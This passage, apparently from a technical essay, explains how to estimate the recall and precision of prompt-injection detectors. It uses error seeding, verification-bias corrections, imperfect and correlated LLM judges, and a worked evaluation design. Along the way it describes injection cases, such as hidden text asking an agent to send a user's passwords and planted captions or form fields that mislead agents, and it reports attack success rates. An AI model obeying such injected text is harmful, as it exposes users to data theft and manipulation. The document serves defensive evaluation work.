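Software testers call this error seeding. They add known bugs to a program, see what share of them a test finds, and assume that it finds the same share of the bugs that were already there. In the example, the detector catches only 60% of the 50 unplanted attacks, but the calculation assumes it catches 95%, the rate for the planted ones. The estimated number of unplanted attacks is therefore more than a third too low, and the estimated number of missed attacks is about 2 instead of 20.

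Evidence from software testing suggests that this kind of error can be severe. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Dolan-Gavitt and Leek (2022) compared planted bugs with natural ones using fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs. The planted bugs were significantly easier to find, even though recent planting tools had made them harder. None of the fuzzers found any of the 50 natural bugs, so error seeding would have estimated that there were none, whatever share of the planted bugs the fuzzers had found. Dolan-Gavitt and Leek suggest that the two kinds of bug sit in different places relative to the main path that fuzzers follow through a program.

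With injections, error seeding could also overestimate the number of unplanted attacks. Much of the injected text on public web pages is crude, so if the planted attacks are sophisticated, the detector might have lower recall on them than on attacks already present in the content.

A weaker assumption helps if the benchmark is varied enough. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) assume only that labelled and unlabelled positives are alike once certain recorded features are taken into account. For injections, this could mean estimating the number of unplanted attacks separately for each type of attack. Suppose 20 of the 500 planted attacks contain no explicit instruction, and the detector caught 5 of these and 470 of the other 480. If 6 of the 30 unplanted attacks it caught also contain no explicit instruction, the estimate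 is 24/0.979 + 6/0.25, or about 49, close to the true 50.

But this improvement depends heavily on those 20 planted attacks. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of 5 out of 20 runs from about 9% to 49%, so if 6 implicit attacks were found, the true total could be anywhere from 12 to 69. Like standardisation, the method can't correct for attack types that the benchmark lacks.

### When missed attacks are rare

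Reviewers can avoid these assumptions by checking a random sample of unflagged items, but the sample may have to be enormous. Suppose a detector flags 100 real injections and passes one million items, and reviewers check 3,000 of the million and find no injections. The detector could still have missed hundreds, because even one injection per 3,000 passed items would add up to about 333 in the million, and a sample of 3,000 could easily contain none of them.

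However, if 1,000 injections remained among the million, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, the check rules out only numbers above about 1,000. With 1,000 missed injections, recall would be 100/1,100, or 9%. The next table shows how the limit changes with the size of the sample, assuming that reviewers never find an injection:

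| Unflagged items checked | Injections that could remain | Lowest recall consistent with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 78% |
| 300,000 | 8 | 93% |

Tang and colleagues give an exact formula for this limit but use a two-sided interval, which is a little more cautious. After 3,000 checks that find no injections, the interval still allows for up to about 1,230 remaining injections and a recall as low as 7.5%.

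Finding a single injection doesn't settle the matter. Each of the 3,000 checked items represents 333 others, so one injection changes the estimated number of missed attacks from 0 to 333 and the estimated recall from 100% to 23%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their cancer example, where 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy:

| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
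|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only some of the people who tested negative had been examined for the disease, and none of those were found to have it. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

The usual ways of calculating a confidence interval don't reveal the problem. Bootstrapping, for example, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the checked items. If none of them is a missed injection, no resample will contain one, and estimated recall will be 100% every time. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations of 5,000-person screening studies, with 10% of participants checked, the nominal 95% intervals for the area under the ROC curve contained the true value only 77% of the time. They doubt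 that any correction can work when the checked sample contains no missed cases. An exact upper limit, like the one in the first table, at least shows how little the sample has ruled out.

Small samples of unflagged records can give imprecise estimates of sensitivity even when missed cases are fairly common. Tang and colleagues tested their method on an algorithm that searches hospital records for breast cancer that has returned. Reviewers had already read every record, so the true sensitivity was known to be 63% for cancers that returned within three years. The algorithm had missed about 40 cases among roughly 2,370 unflagged patients, or 1 in 60. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged records, which contained about two missed cases on average, and estimated sensitivity from each sample. In 95% of the samples, the estimate was between 45% and 87%. Missed injections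 will often be much rarer than 1 in 60.

Small samples can also introduce bias. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, simulated studies in which 200 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, took a test with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 60%. Both Begg–Greenes and inverse-probability weighting underestimated the sensitivity by about 6 percentage points on average. With 1,000 patients, the bias almost disappeared.

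### Sampling by detector score

Missed injections may be more common just below a detector's threshold than among items with very low scores. Reviewers can therefore check a larger share of the unflagged items that score near the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the million unflagged items contain 200 injections, with 150 of them among the 50,000 highest-scoring items. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.6 injections on average and would often contain none. If reviewers instead check 2,000 of the 50,000 and 1,000 of the rest, they can expect to find 6 in the high-scoring group. Each has a weight of 25, which gives the correct estimate of 150 for that group.

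The reviewers will probably find no injections in their 1,000 checks of the low-scoring group, but there could still be up to about 2,800 among the remaining 950,000 items. A random sample of 3,000 in which no injections were found would give a tighter upper limit of 1,000, because more of the checks would go to low-scoring items. Sampling by score gives a better estimate of the near misses but a weaker guarantee about injections that the detector scores as clearly benign, which may be the ones an attacker has worked hardest to disguise.

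At a minimum, every item needs some chance of being checked. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) deals with a similar problem in databases, where a cheap model scores every record and an expensive one checks a sample. A record's chance of being checked depends partly on the square root of the cheap model's score and partly on a uniform draw, which keeps every record's chance at or above a set minimum. Without the uniform draw, the sample could miss an entire kind of positive that the cheap model scores low, and the estimated recall would be wrong.

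The gain from using scores may be modest. Tang and colleagues first check a random pilot sample of unflagged records, then shift the remaining checks towards higher-risk groups if the pilot suggests that this will help. In simulations where risk scores strongly predicted missed cases, this reduced the typical error by about 4%. On the breast cancer records it gave no consistent improvement. Scores from a different detector might work better, since it may give high scores to cases that the first detector missed with high confidence.

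### When checking depends on unrecorded facts

Security teams rarely check a random sample of unflagged items. They look at a message because a user complained that the agent did something strange, or because money went missing. Injections are then more likely to be checked than benign items with the same score, for reasons that may not be in the log. This makes the fraction p₀ too high and the corrected recall too low. If injections are instead less likely to be checked, perhaps because some go unnoticed and draw no complaints, the corrected recall will be too high.

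Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that shows how much this matters. Let k be the chance that an unflagged injection gets a check, divided by the chance for an unflagged benign item. The odds of injection among the checked items are then k times the true odds, so dividing by k recovers the truth. Nobody usually knows k, but evaluators can try a range of plausible values. In the cancer scan example, 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which is odds of 5 to 35. Assuming that the biopsied patients with abnormal scans are typical, the results are:

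| k | Estimated missed cancers | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 43% |
| 1 | 50 | 57% |
| 2 | 27 | 71% |

Evaluators who won't assume any range for k can still calculate which sensitivities and specificities fit the observed data. Kosinski and Barnhart call this set the "test ignorance region". For the heart scan, sensitivity could be anywhere from 14% to 99.6%. It is lowest if every unchecked patient with a negative scan has heart disease and no unchecked patient with a positive scan does, and highest if the reverse is true. Since 82% of the patients never had an angiogram, the precision of the corrected figure, 81.9%, comes almost entirely from the assumption about who had one.

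Kosinski and Barnhart also developed a statistical model in which the chance of an angiogram can depend on the disease itself. Applying this model to the same patients, Arifin and Yusof estimate a sensitivity of 71% instead of 82%, and a precision of 66% instead of 46%. Precision changes too because it avoids this bias only when checking depends on the test result alone, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out. The data can't show which model is right. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that researchers have to use their knowledge of how the study worked to determine why a check is missing.

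In one study of a needle test for breast cancer, later follow-up suggests that the simple correction made the sensitivity estimate worse. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, report that 771 tumours tested negative. Doctors biopsied 139 of these and found 24 cancers, or 17%. Applying that rate to the other 632 tumours adds about 109 missed cancers and gives a sensitivity of 86.3%. But doctors had followed 472 of the 632 with later scans, and only one was malignant, whereas the correction predicts about 82. Counting the follow-up results along with the biopsies gives a sensitivity of 97.0%.

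Follow-up scans are less reliable than biopsies, but they are unlikely to have missed some 80 cancers. More likely, doctors biopsied the tumours that looked most suspicious on the original scans. The records included how suspicious each tumour looked, but the simple correction uses only the needle test result. A security team that investigates unflagged messages after complaints would make the same mistake if it applied the injection rate in those messages to all its other traffic. Drawing unflagged items at random makes k equal to 1 by design, provided the reviewers check every item they draw, including those that are long, private or hard to read.

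## When the judge of what counts as an injection makes mistakes

The corrections for selective checking all treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth. But with text that strangers wrote, a person or a language model has to decide what counts as an injection, and both sometimes get it wrong.

### What counts as an injection

Hidden text that tells an agent to send a stranger the user's passwords is an injection on any definition, but other cases are less clear. Google's researchers found website owners who had left instructions for AI summarisers to add relevant context. They considered these benign, but noted that the same technique would be malicious if it added misinformation. Some sites tried to keep AI systems away. Many of these simply posted notices asking them not to crawl the site, but one tried to waste their resources by luring them to a page of text that never finishes loading.

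A reviewer could count any instruction that a page's author addresses to a model, only instructions with hostile intent, or only attacks that work on a particular agent. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a detector screens 10,000 web pages:

| Text on the page | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Security tutorial quoting an attack | 100 | 60 |
| "Do not train on this" notice | 100 | 30 |
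| Helpful instruction to summarisers | 50 | 30 |
| Attempt to manipulate search results | 40 | 32 |
| Attempt to steal data | 10 | 9 |
| None of these | 9,700 | 10 |

Suppose also that five of the attempts at manipulation or theft would work on the agent in question, and that the detector flags four of them. Its scores are then:

| Definition | Injections | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
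|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any instruction to a model | 200 | 51% | 0.7% | 59% |
| Hostile intent | 50 | 82% | 1.3% | 24% |
| Works on this agent | 5 | 80% | 1.7% | 2% |

The detector flags the same 171 pages in every row, yet two teams could report precisions of 59% and 2% for it without either making a mistake.

The first definition is the easiest to apply, since reviewers need only the text, but it includes harmless notices. The second requires reviewers to guess what the author wanted, and they will disagree about whether search manipulation is hostile or just marketing. The third replaces guesswork with an experiment, but the labels then depend on the agent, so a quoted attack in a tutorial would count as an injection for any agent that obeys it.

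Whether an injection "works" also depends on the definition of success. Chen and colleagues found that the original BrowseSafe++ injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks when an attack had to achieve its whole goal to count. In another of their tests, which also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.7% of pages. The two tests also used different tasks and instructions, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

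A benchmark's labels and its detectors may define an injection differently. Chen and colleagues had a panel of models pick out pages containing an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task. But they prompted the general-purpose detectors to prefer the "safe" label for legitimate content unless there is clear malicious intent. A notice telling AI visitors to leave arguably meets the first definition but not the second, so a detector that followed its prompt would label the notice safe and lose recall. This could explain some of the misses by cautious models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many injections meet only the first definition.

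### How an imperfect reference changes the scores

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition, but the reference standard applies it imperfectly. A detector with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens 100,000 tool outputs, 5% of which contain an injection. The reference, which could be a person or a model, has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Given an output's true status, the two make their errors independently, an assumption called conditional independence. On average, the results are:

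| | Reference: injection | Reference: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,619 | 1,831 | 5,450 |
| Not flagged | 2,281 | 92,269 | 94,550 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The detector's apparent recall is 61% (3,619 out of 5,900), although its true recall is 90%. Its apparent precision is 66% (3,619 out of 5,450), although 83% of the flagged outputs (4,500) are injections. Its apparent false-positive rate is 1.9%, almost twice the true rate.

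Apparent recall is too low because 1,900 of the reference's 5,900 "injections" are benign, and the detector correctly lets nearly all of them through. Apparent precision is too low mainly because the reference misses 900 injections that the detector catches. Fixing one kind of reference error therefore does little for the other score. When injections are rare, the reference's false alarms distort apparent recall more than its misses do. A reference that never missed an injection would raise apparent recall only to 65%, while one with a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 88%.

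### Correcting for known error rates

If the reference's own recall and specificity are known, simple algebra recovers the detector's true scores. Write T for the detector's result and R for the reference's, with + for injection and − for benign. Let Se_R and Sp_R be the reference's recall and specificity, and as before let π be the prevalence, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then:

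P(T+) = π × r + (1 − π) × f

P(T+, R−) = π × r × (1 − Se_R) + (1 − π) × f × Sp_R

Multiplying the first line by Sp_R and subtracting the second removes the detector's false alarms:

Sp_R × P(T+) − P(T+, R−) = π × r × (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)

Doing the same for all outputs, flagged or not, gives:

Sp_R − P(R−) = π × (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)

Dividing one by the other leaves the true recall:

r = (Sp_R × P(T+) − P(T+, R−)) / (Sp_R − P(R−))

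In the example this is (0.98 × 0.0545 − 0.01831) / (0.98 − 0.941), which is exactly 90%. The matching formula for the detector's specificity is:

specificity = (Se_R × P(T−) − P(T−, R+)) / (Se_R − P(R+))

This gives 99%. Gart and Buck published one version of the correction, and Staquet and colleagues published another. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) show in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* that the two are equivalent.

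The same equations give the prevalence, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (P(R+) + Sp_R − 1) / (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)

Here π is 0.039/0.78, or 5%, whereas the reference alone would have given 5.9%. True precision is then π × r / P(T+), or 83%.

These formulas are exact only if the reference's error rates are exact. The denominator in the recall formula is just 0.039, so a small mistake about specificity has a huge effect:

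| Assumed specificity of the reference | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 97% | 119% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 73% |

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that the method can produce impossible values like the 119% when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. Most injection data will have a prevalence below 10%. To estimate the reference's specificity, a team could have experts recheck a random sample of benign outputs. If the reference had mislabelled 10 out of 500, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 96.4% to 99.0%, and the corrected recall could be anywhere from 72% to well over 100%. With 200 errors in 10,000, the range for corrected recall would narrow to 85–97%.

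Borrowing the error rates from another study takes less work but is risky. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyse a study of a cell test for precancerous anal lesions, with biopsy as the reference. They take the biopsy's sensitivity (74%) and specificity (91%) from earlier research, and their correction raises the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89% (95% interval 79% to 95%). But if the biopsy's specificity had been 95% in these patients, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%, which is outside that interval.

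### Corrections for language models as judges

Researchers have recently applied these formulas to language models that grade other models' work. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate the judge's error rates from items that both humans and the judge have labelled, then use those rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the test data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator.

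Lee and colleagues also show that an uncorrected judge overestimates the share of positive items when the true share is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), where Se and Sp are the judge's recall and specificity, and underestimates it when the true share is above that threshold. For a judge with the reference's error rates in the example, the threshold is 9.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, that judge would label 2.1% of outputs as injections, about 20 times the true share.

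At such a low prevalence, the correction may not give a useful estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers are similar. On labelled pairs, the model was right about 91 of the 94 that were not similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the model labels less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. For injections, a result of zero could just mean that they are too rare for the judge to measure.

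The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate wherever it is used. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two language models answered biology questions, and a third judged whether each answer was correct. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them while giving a confident result.

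Comparing two detectors' precision carries the same risk, because each detector gives the judge a different selection of flagged items. Suppose two detectors each flag 1,000 items. A's flags include 500 injections and 500 benign items, many of them security tutorials. B's include 550 injections and 450 ordinary benign items. The judge recognises 90% of the injections in both sets, but wrongly calls 40% of A's benign items injections and only 5% of B's. If the team measures the judge's errors on B's items and applies them to both detectors, it gets:

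| | True precision | According to the judge | After shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| B | 55% | 52% | 55% |

The judge ranks the detectors in the wrong order, and the correction widens the gap. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each detector would fix this.

Prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler also tests, starts from human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. In its simplest form, the estimate is the injection rate that humans find in a random sample, plus the difference between the judge's rate on all items and its rate on that sample. If humans find injections in 5.2% of the sample, and the judge flags 6.3% of the sample but 5.9% of all items, the estimate is 4.8%. This method needs no separate estimates of the judge's recall and specificity, but it needs human labels from each population of interest. In Fiedler's simulations,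 it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was poor.

### When the detector and the reference make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Two language models may both misclassify a tutorial as an injection, or both miss an instruction that never uses the word "ignore". In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction failed when the errors of the test and the reference were clearly correlated.

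In the example, the detector misses 500 injections and the reference misses 1,000. Suppose the reference's misses include all 500 of the detector's. The correction then gives a recall of 100.3%, although the true value is still 90%. The data contain no sign of those 500 attacks because neither the detector nor the reference flagged them.

Shared false alarms raise apparent precision in a similar way. If the reference also mislabels all 950 benign outputs that the detector wrongly flags, apparent precision rises to 91%, above the true 83%. So an imperfect reference makes a detector look worse if their errors are independent, but can make it look better if the two share errors.

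Having an expert recheck only the items on which the detector and the reference disagree, which clinicians call discrepant analysis, gives biased results even if the expert is never wrong. With independent errors, the 4,112 disagreements in the example include 1,300 injections. Correcting the reference's labels on these items gives a recall of 91.9%, which is slightly too high because the 100 injections that both missed still count as benign. With the shared errors just described, rechecking gives a recall and precision of 100%. The expert resolves every disagreement in the detector's favour but never sees the 500 missed injections or the 950 false alarms, because the detector and the reference agreed on all of them. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would have exposed both kinds of error.

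Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is:

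effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three, the effective number is 1.4. Using models from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

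*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither study used injections, on which judges' errors could be more or less correlated, but both are good reasons not to treat a panel's unanimous verdict as proof.

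### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

When the error rates of every available judge are unknown, a latent class model can be used to estimate them. It treats each item's true status as unknown and finds the error rates that best explain how often several tests agree. Hui and Walter's 1980 version needs only two tests and two populations.

The model's six unknowns are the recall and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. Two tests can give four combinations of results, and since the four proportions add up to 1, each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, just enough to solve for the six unknowns. One population would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

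To get this solution, Hui and Walter assume that:

- the two tests make their errors independently, given an item's true status;
- each test has the same recall and specificity in both populations;
- the two populations have different prevalences.

The equations also have a solution in which "injection" and "benign" are swapped, so users have to assume that the tests are better than guessing. Only the requirement that prevalence differ between the two populations is easy to satisfy, for example by combining an inbox with random web pages. But a detector's false-positive rate can differ greatly between kinds of text, as PIGuard's did between BIPIA and AgentDojo. The more the two populations differ, the less plausible it is that each detector is equally accurate on both.

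Shared errors cause worse trouble. If two detectors always give the same answer, the model concludes that both are perfect, even if they are two copies of one bad detector. For a less extreme case, suppose two detectors learned from similar data. Each catches 60% of injections and flags 1.5% of benign items, but their results overlap heavily:

| | Both flag | Only the first | Only the second | Neither flags |
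|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 55% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Benign items | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

If 20% of the items in one population and 2% in the other are injections, the Hui–Walter solution is:

| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each detector | 60% | 92% |
| False-positive rate of each detector | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Prevalence in the first population | 20% | 14% |
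| Prevalence in the second population | 2% | 2.5% |

When both detectors are wrong about an item, the model usually is too. It counts most of the missed injections as benign and most of the falsely flagged items as injections. The estimates reproduce the observed proportions exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal these errors. The model estimates six unknowns from six numbers, which leaves no information for testing its assumptions.

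More tests or populations provide some extra information but don't remove the errors that all the tests share. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's related method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Across four datasets, neither this method nor weighting the judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

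### The panel that labelled BrowseSafe++

A panel of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked out the production injections in BrowseSafe++. Each model judged every candidate page twice, and Chen and colleagues kept pages with at least four of the six votes. A model that gives the same answer both times in effect votes once, so the rule is close to requiring a majority of the three models.

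The panel also voted on the 7,297 attacks from the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark and accepted all of them, so its recall on that kind of synthetic attack is close to 100%. This result doesn't show how many production attacks the panel missed or how many harmless pages it accepted as attacks.

The second number could be large because the panel accepted only 5.3% of almost 1.1 million candidates. If the panel's specificity were 99% and its recall 90%, about 10,400 of the 58,036 accepted pages (18%) would contain no injection. At a specificity of 99.9%, the share would be about 2%. A classifier or a text pattern had already flagged every candidate, so many of the harmless ones probably looked like attacks, and a 1% error rate on them is plausible. Later stages may have removed some mistakes. Human reviewers also inspected about 10% of the rewritten pages, but Chen and colleagues don't report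 how many wrong labels the reviewers found.

GPT-5.5 voted on the panel and was also one of the detectors compared later. Clinicians call this incorporation bias, because the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. When GPT-5.5 voted twice against a real injection, the page could enter the benchmark only if both other models voted for it twice. The benchmark therefore under-represents the injections GPT-5.5 misses, and the model's measured recall of 98% is probably too high.

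The size of the bias depends on how much the panel's errors overlap. Suppose each of the three models catches 90% of injections and gives the same answer when voting as when tested. If their errors are independent, GPT-5.5's measured recall would be 91.7%, close to the true 90%. But if each of the other two catches only half of the injections that GPT-5.5 misses, its measured recall would be 97.3%. Measured recall would also be too high for any other detector that misses the same injections, even if it had no vote.

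Harmless pages that the panel accepted as injections would also raise GPT-5.5's score. If GPT-5.5 mistook a quoted attack for a real one and another model agreed, the panel would label the quotation an injection, and flagging it again would count as a success. This does not happen on the control pages, where GPT-5.5 raised false alarms 21% of the time in HTML.

Claude Sonnet 5 also had two roles. It screened the control pages, and Chen and colleagues later tested it as a detector. The screening should have especially lowered its own false-positive rate, since it had passed every control page. Yet as a detector it flagged between 21% and 28% of them, depending on the format, so its verdict must depend heavily on how the question is asked. Without the screening, its false-positive rate might have been even higher, but the published results can't show by how much.

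Chen and colleagues don't publish the panel's prompt or each model's votes. With the votes, anyone could measure GPT-5.5's recall on only the pages that the other two models accepted with all four of their votes. Those pages would have entered the benchmark however GPT-5.5 voted, so its votes couldn't affect the result. Errors shared by all three models would remain, and measuring them would require human labels for a random sample of both accepted and rejected pages.

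### What disagreement between scanners can show

The scanners that check agent skills disagree with each other far more than language-model judges do. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model to assess a skill's instructions and permissions, flagged 48.7% of the skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.7%, and a static analyser flagged 6.6%. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one.

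Koc and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two scanners agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranges from 0.045 to 0.082 across the three pairs of scanners. These values are low partly because the scanners flag such different numbers of skills. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their kappa would have been only 0.16. But this doesn't explain the kappa of 0.054 between VirusTotal and the static analyser, which flag similar numbers of skills and could have reached about 0.9.

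Low agreement means that the scanners can't all be accurate tests for the same thing, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. SkillSpector flagged 29,570 skills that VirusTotal passed. If those skills are dangerous, VirusTotal missed them, and if they are harmless, SkillSpector raised false alarms. The counts are compatible with either explanation, because two scanners run on one set of skills give three independent numbers for five unknowns (the share of skills that are dangerous, and each scanner's sensitivity and specificity).

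The two scanners could also disagree often and both be right, because VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions.

The registry's verdicts seem to support this. Of the 206 skills labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of those labelled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. But a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced these verdicts after reading the scanners' results. This is incorporation bias again, so the percentages partly reflect which scanner the model relied on for each kind of problem. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that SkillSpector and the verdicts may also agree because both rely on language models.

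In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement on another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers suspected many flags were false alarms, so they used a language model to compare flagged skills with the software projects that contained them. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases still looked suspicious.

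That result doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a case as suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project looked suspicious, so they would have missed a malicious skill inside an innocent project. Two researchers also inspected a random sample of 18 projects and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% of the projects being malicious.

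Scanners sometimes disagree only about what to call a problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill containing a command that downloads a program and runs it. One scanner reported this as a supply-chain attack and another as data theft. Anyone comparing the two reports by category would count two problems, although both scanners had found the same command. Agreement between scanners can also be misleading. The paper points out that if several of them look for similar threats, they may all pass a skill because they share a blind spot.

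## Designing an evaluation whose errors can be corrected

An evaluator can measure most of the errors described so far, but only by collecting the right data before scoring. The most practical design combines planted attacks with a random sample of real traffic.

### What planted attacks do well

A planted attack is certain to be present, even if nobody reading the text would notice it. One attack in WAInjectBench alters a product image so that its automatic caption reads, "The actual price is $2.00, not $23.50." Another marks a form field as the right place to enter an address, but whatever the agent types there goes to the attacker. A reviewer who met either text in ordinary traffic would probably call it benign, so planting may be the only way to measure recall on such attacks. Together, all the text detectors that Liu and colleagues tested caught 17 of the 390 attacks that had no explicit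 instruction, a recall of about 4%.

Planted attacks are also repeatable. Chen and colleagues showed each model the same injection on the same page in three text formats. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of the attacks in its best single format, but 88% in at least one of the three. Attacks collected from traffic usually come in only one format, so evaluators can't use them to separate the effect of the format from that of the attack.

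Finally, planting attacks lets evaluators test a dangerous one before anyone uses it. Attempts to extract data were too rare in Khodayari and colleagues' web scan to give a useful estimate of recall, but evaluators can plant hundreds in a benchmark. When Liu and colleagues rewrote planted forum posts and issue reports to remove the explicit instructions, PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36%. Planting in a sandbox also shows what a successful attack would do, which nobody could responsibly test on customers' accounts. Chen and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks when the goal was to change its answer, and on 8% when the goal was to change something in the application.

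### What a sample of real traffic adds

Planted attacks can't show how common real attacks are, which types occur, or how often the detector catches them. Case-control studies in medicine have a similar weakness. Pavlou and colleagues cite Lijmer's finding that these studies overstated diagnostic performance threefold compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together. They add that developers of medical AI still use case-control studies for initial validation, because these studies are convenient and make it easier to establish a reference standard. Planted benchmarks are useful at the same early stage.

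Evaluators should report recall on planted attacks and recall on real attacks separately, because a pooled figure would hide any difference between the two for attacks of the same type. That difference shows how far to trust the planted results for types that haven't yet appeared in traffic.

### A two-part design

The first five steps concern real traffic and the sixth adds the planted attacks.

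1. Define an injection and the target traffic. The definition should settle in advance what to do with quoted attacks and notices to AI visitors. The description of the traffic should name the agent, its tools, the dates and the unit being scored.

2. Run every detector on all the traffic and record each score, the detector's version and the exact text it read. Xiong and Zhang had to draw their audit from a small pool of skills because the public repository of skill files went offline during their study.

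3. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged items, with a known chance of selection for each. Stahlmann and colleagues call this planned partial verification. The evaluators know why some checks are missing because they decided which items to leave out.

4. Give the samples to judges who can't see the detectors' results. Xiong and Zhang's annotators also recorded their confidence, and could answer that the evidence was insufficient instead of having to guess.

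5. Have an expert panel relabel a random subset, including items that the judges called benign. Hiding some planted attacks among the judges' items gives a second check on what the judges miss, although planted attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

6. Plant attacks of each important type in similar content, and run the detectors on them at the same thresholds.

### A worked example

Suppose a recruitment company's agent reads 100,000 job applications in a month. The company runs a detector on all of them without blocking any, and wants to predict how the detector would perform for a new client, a hospital group. All the numbers here are invented.

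| | Applications | Read by judges | Called injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 4,950 | 30 |

Without any correction, recall is 93% (400 of 430) and precision is 80% (400 of 500).

The first correction applies the sampling weights. The judges read half of the flagged applications and one in twenty of the others, so each caught injection counts as 2 and each missed one as 20. The weighted totals are 800 caught and 600 missed, which lowers recall to 57% and leaves precision at 80%.

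The second correction deals with the judges' mistakes. The expert panel, whose verdicts count as correct in this example, rereads some of the same applications:

| | Judges' verdict | Reread by panel | Injections found by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Injection | 400 of 400 | 380 |
| Flagged | Benign | 100 of 100 | 10 |
| Not flagged | Injection | 30 of 30 | 18 |
| Not flagged | Benign | 1,230 of 4,920 | 2 |

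The panel reread only a quarter of the applications in the last row, so each of the two injections it found there represents 80 in the full traffic. The detector therefore missed about 18 × 20 + 2 × 80 = 520 injections and caught 390 × 2 = 780, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 78%. Recall would be 64% if the panel had found one injection in that row and 57% if it had found three. This correction doesn't assume conditional independence, because the panel measures the judges' errors separately for flagged and unflagged applications.

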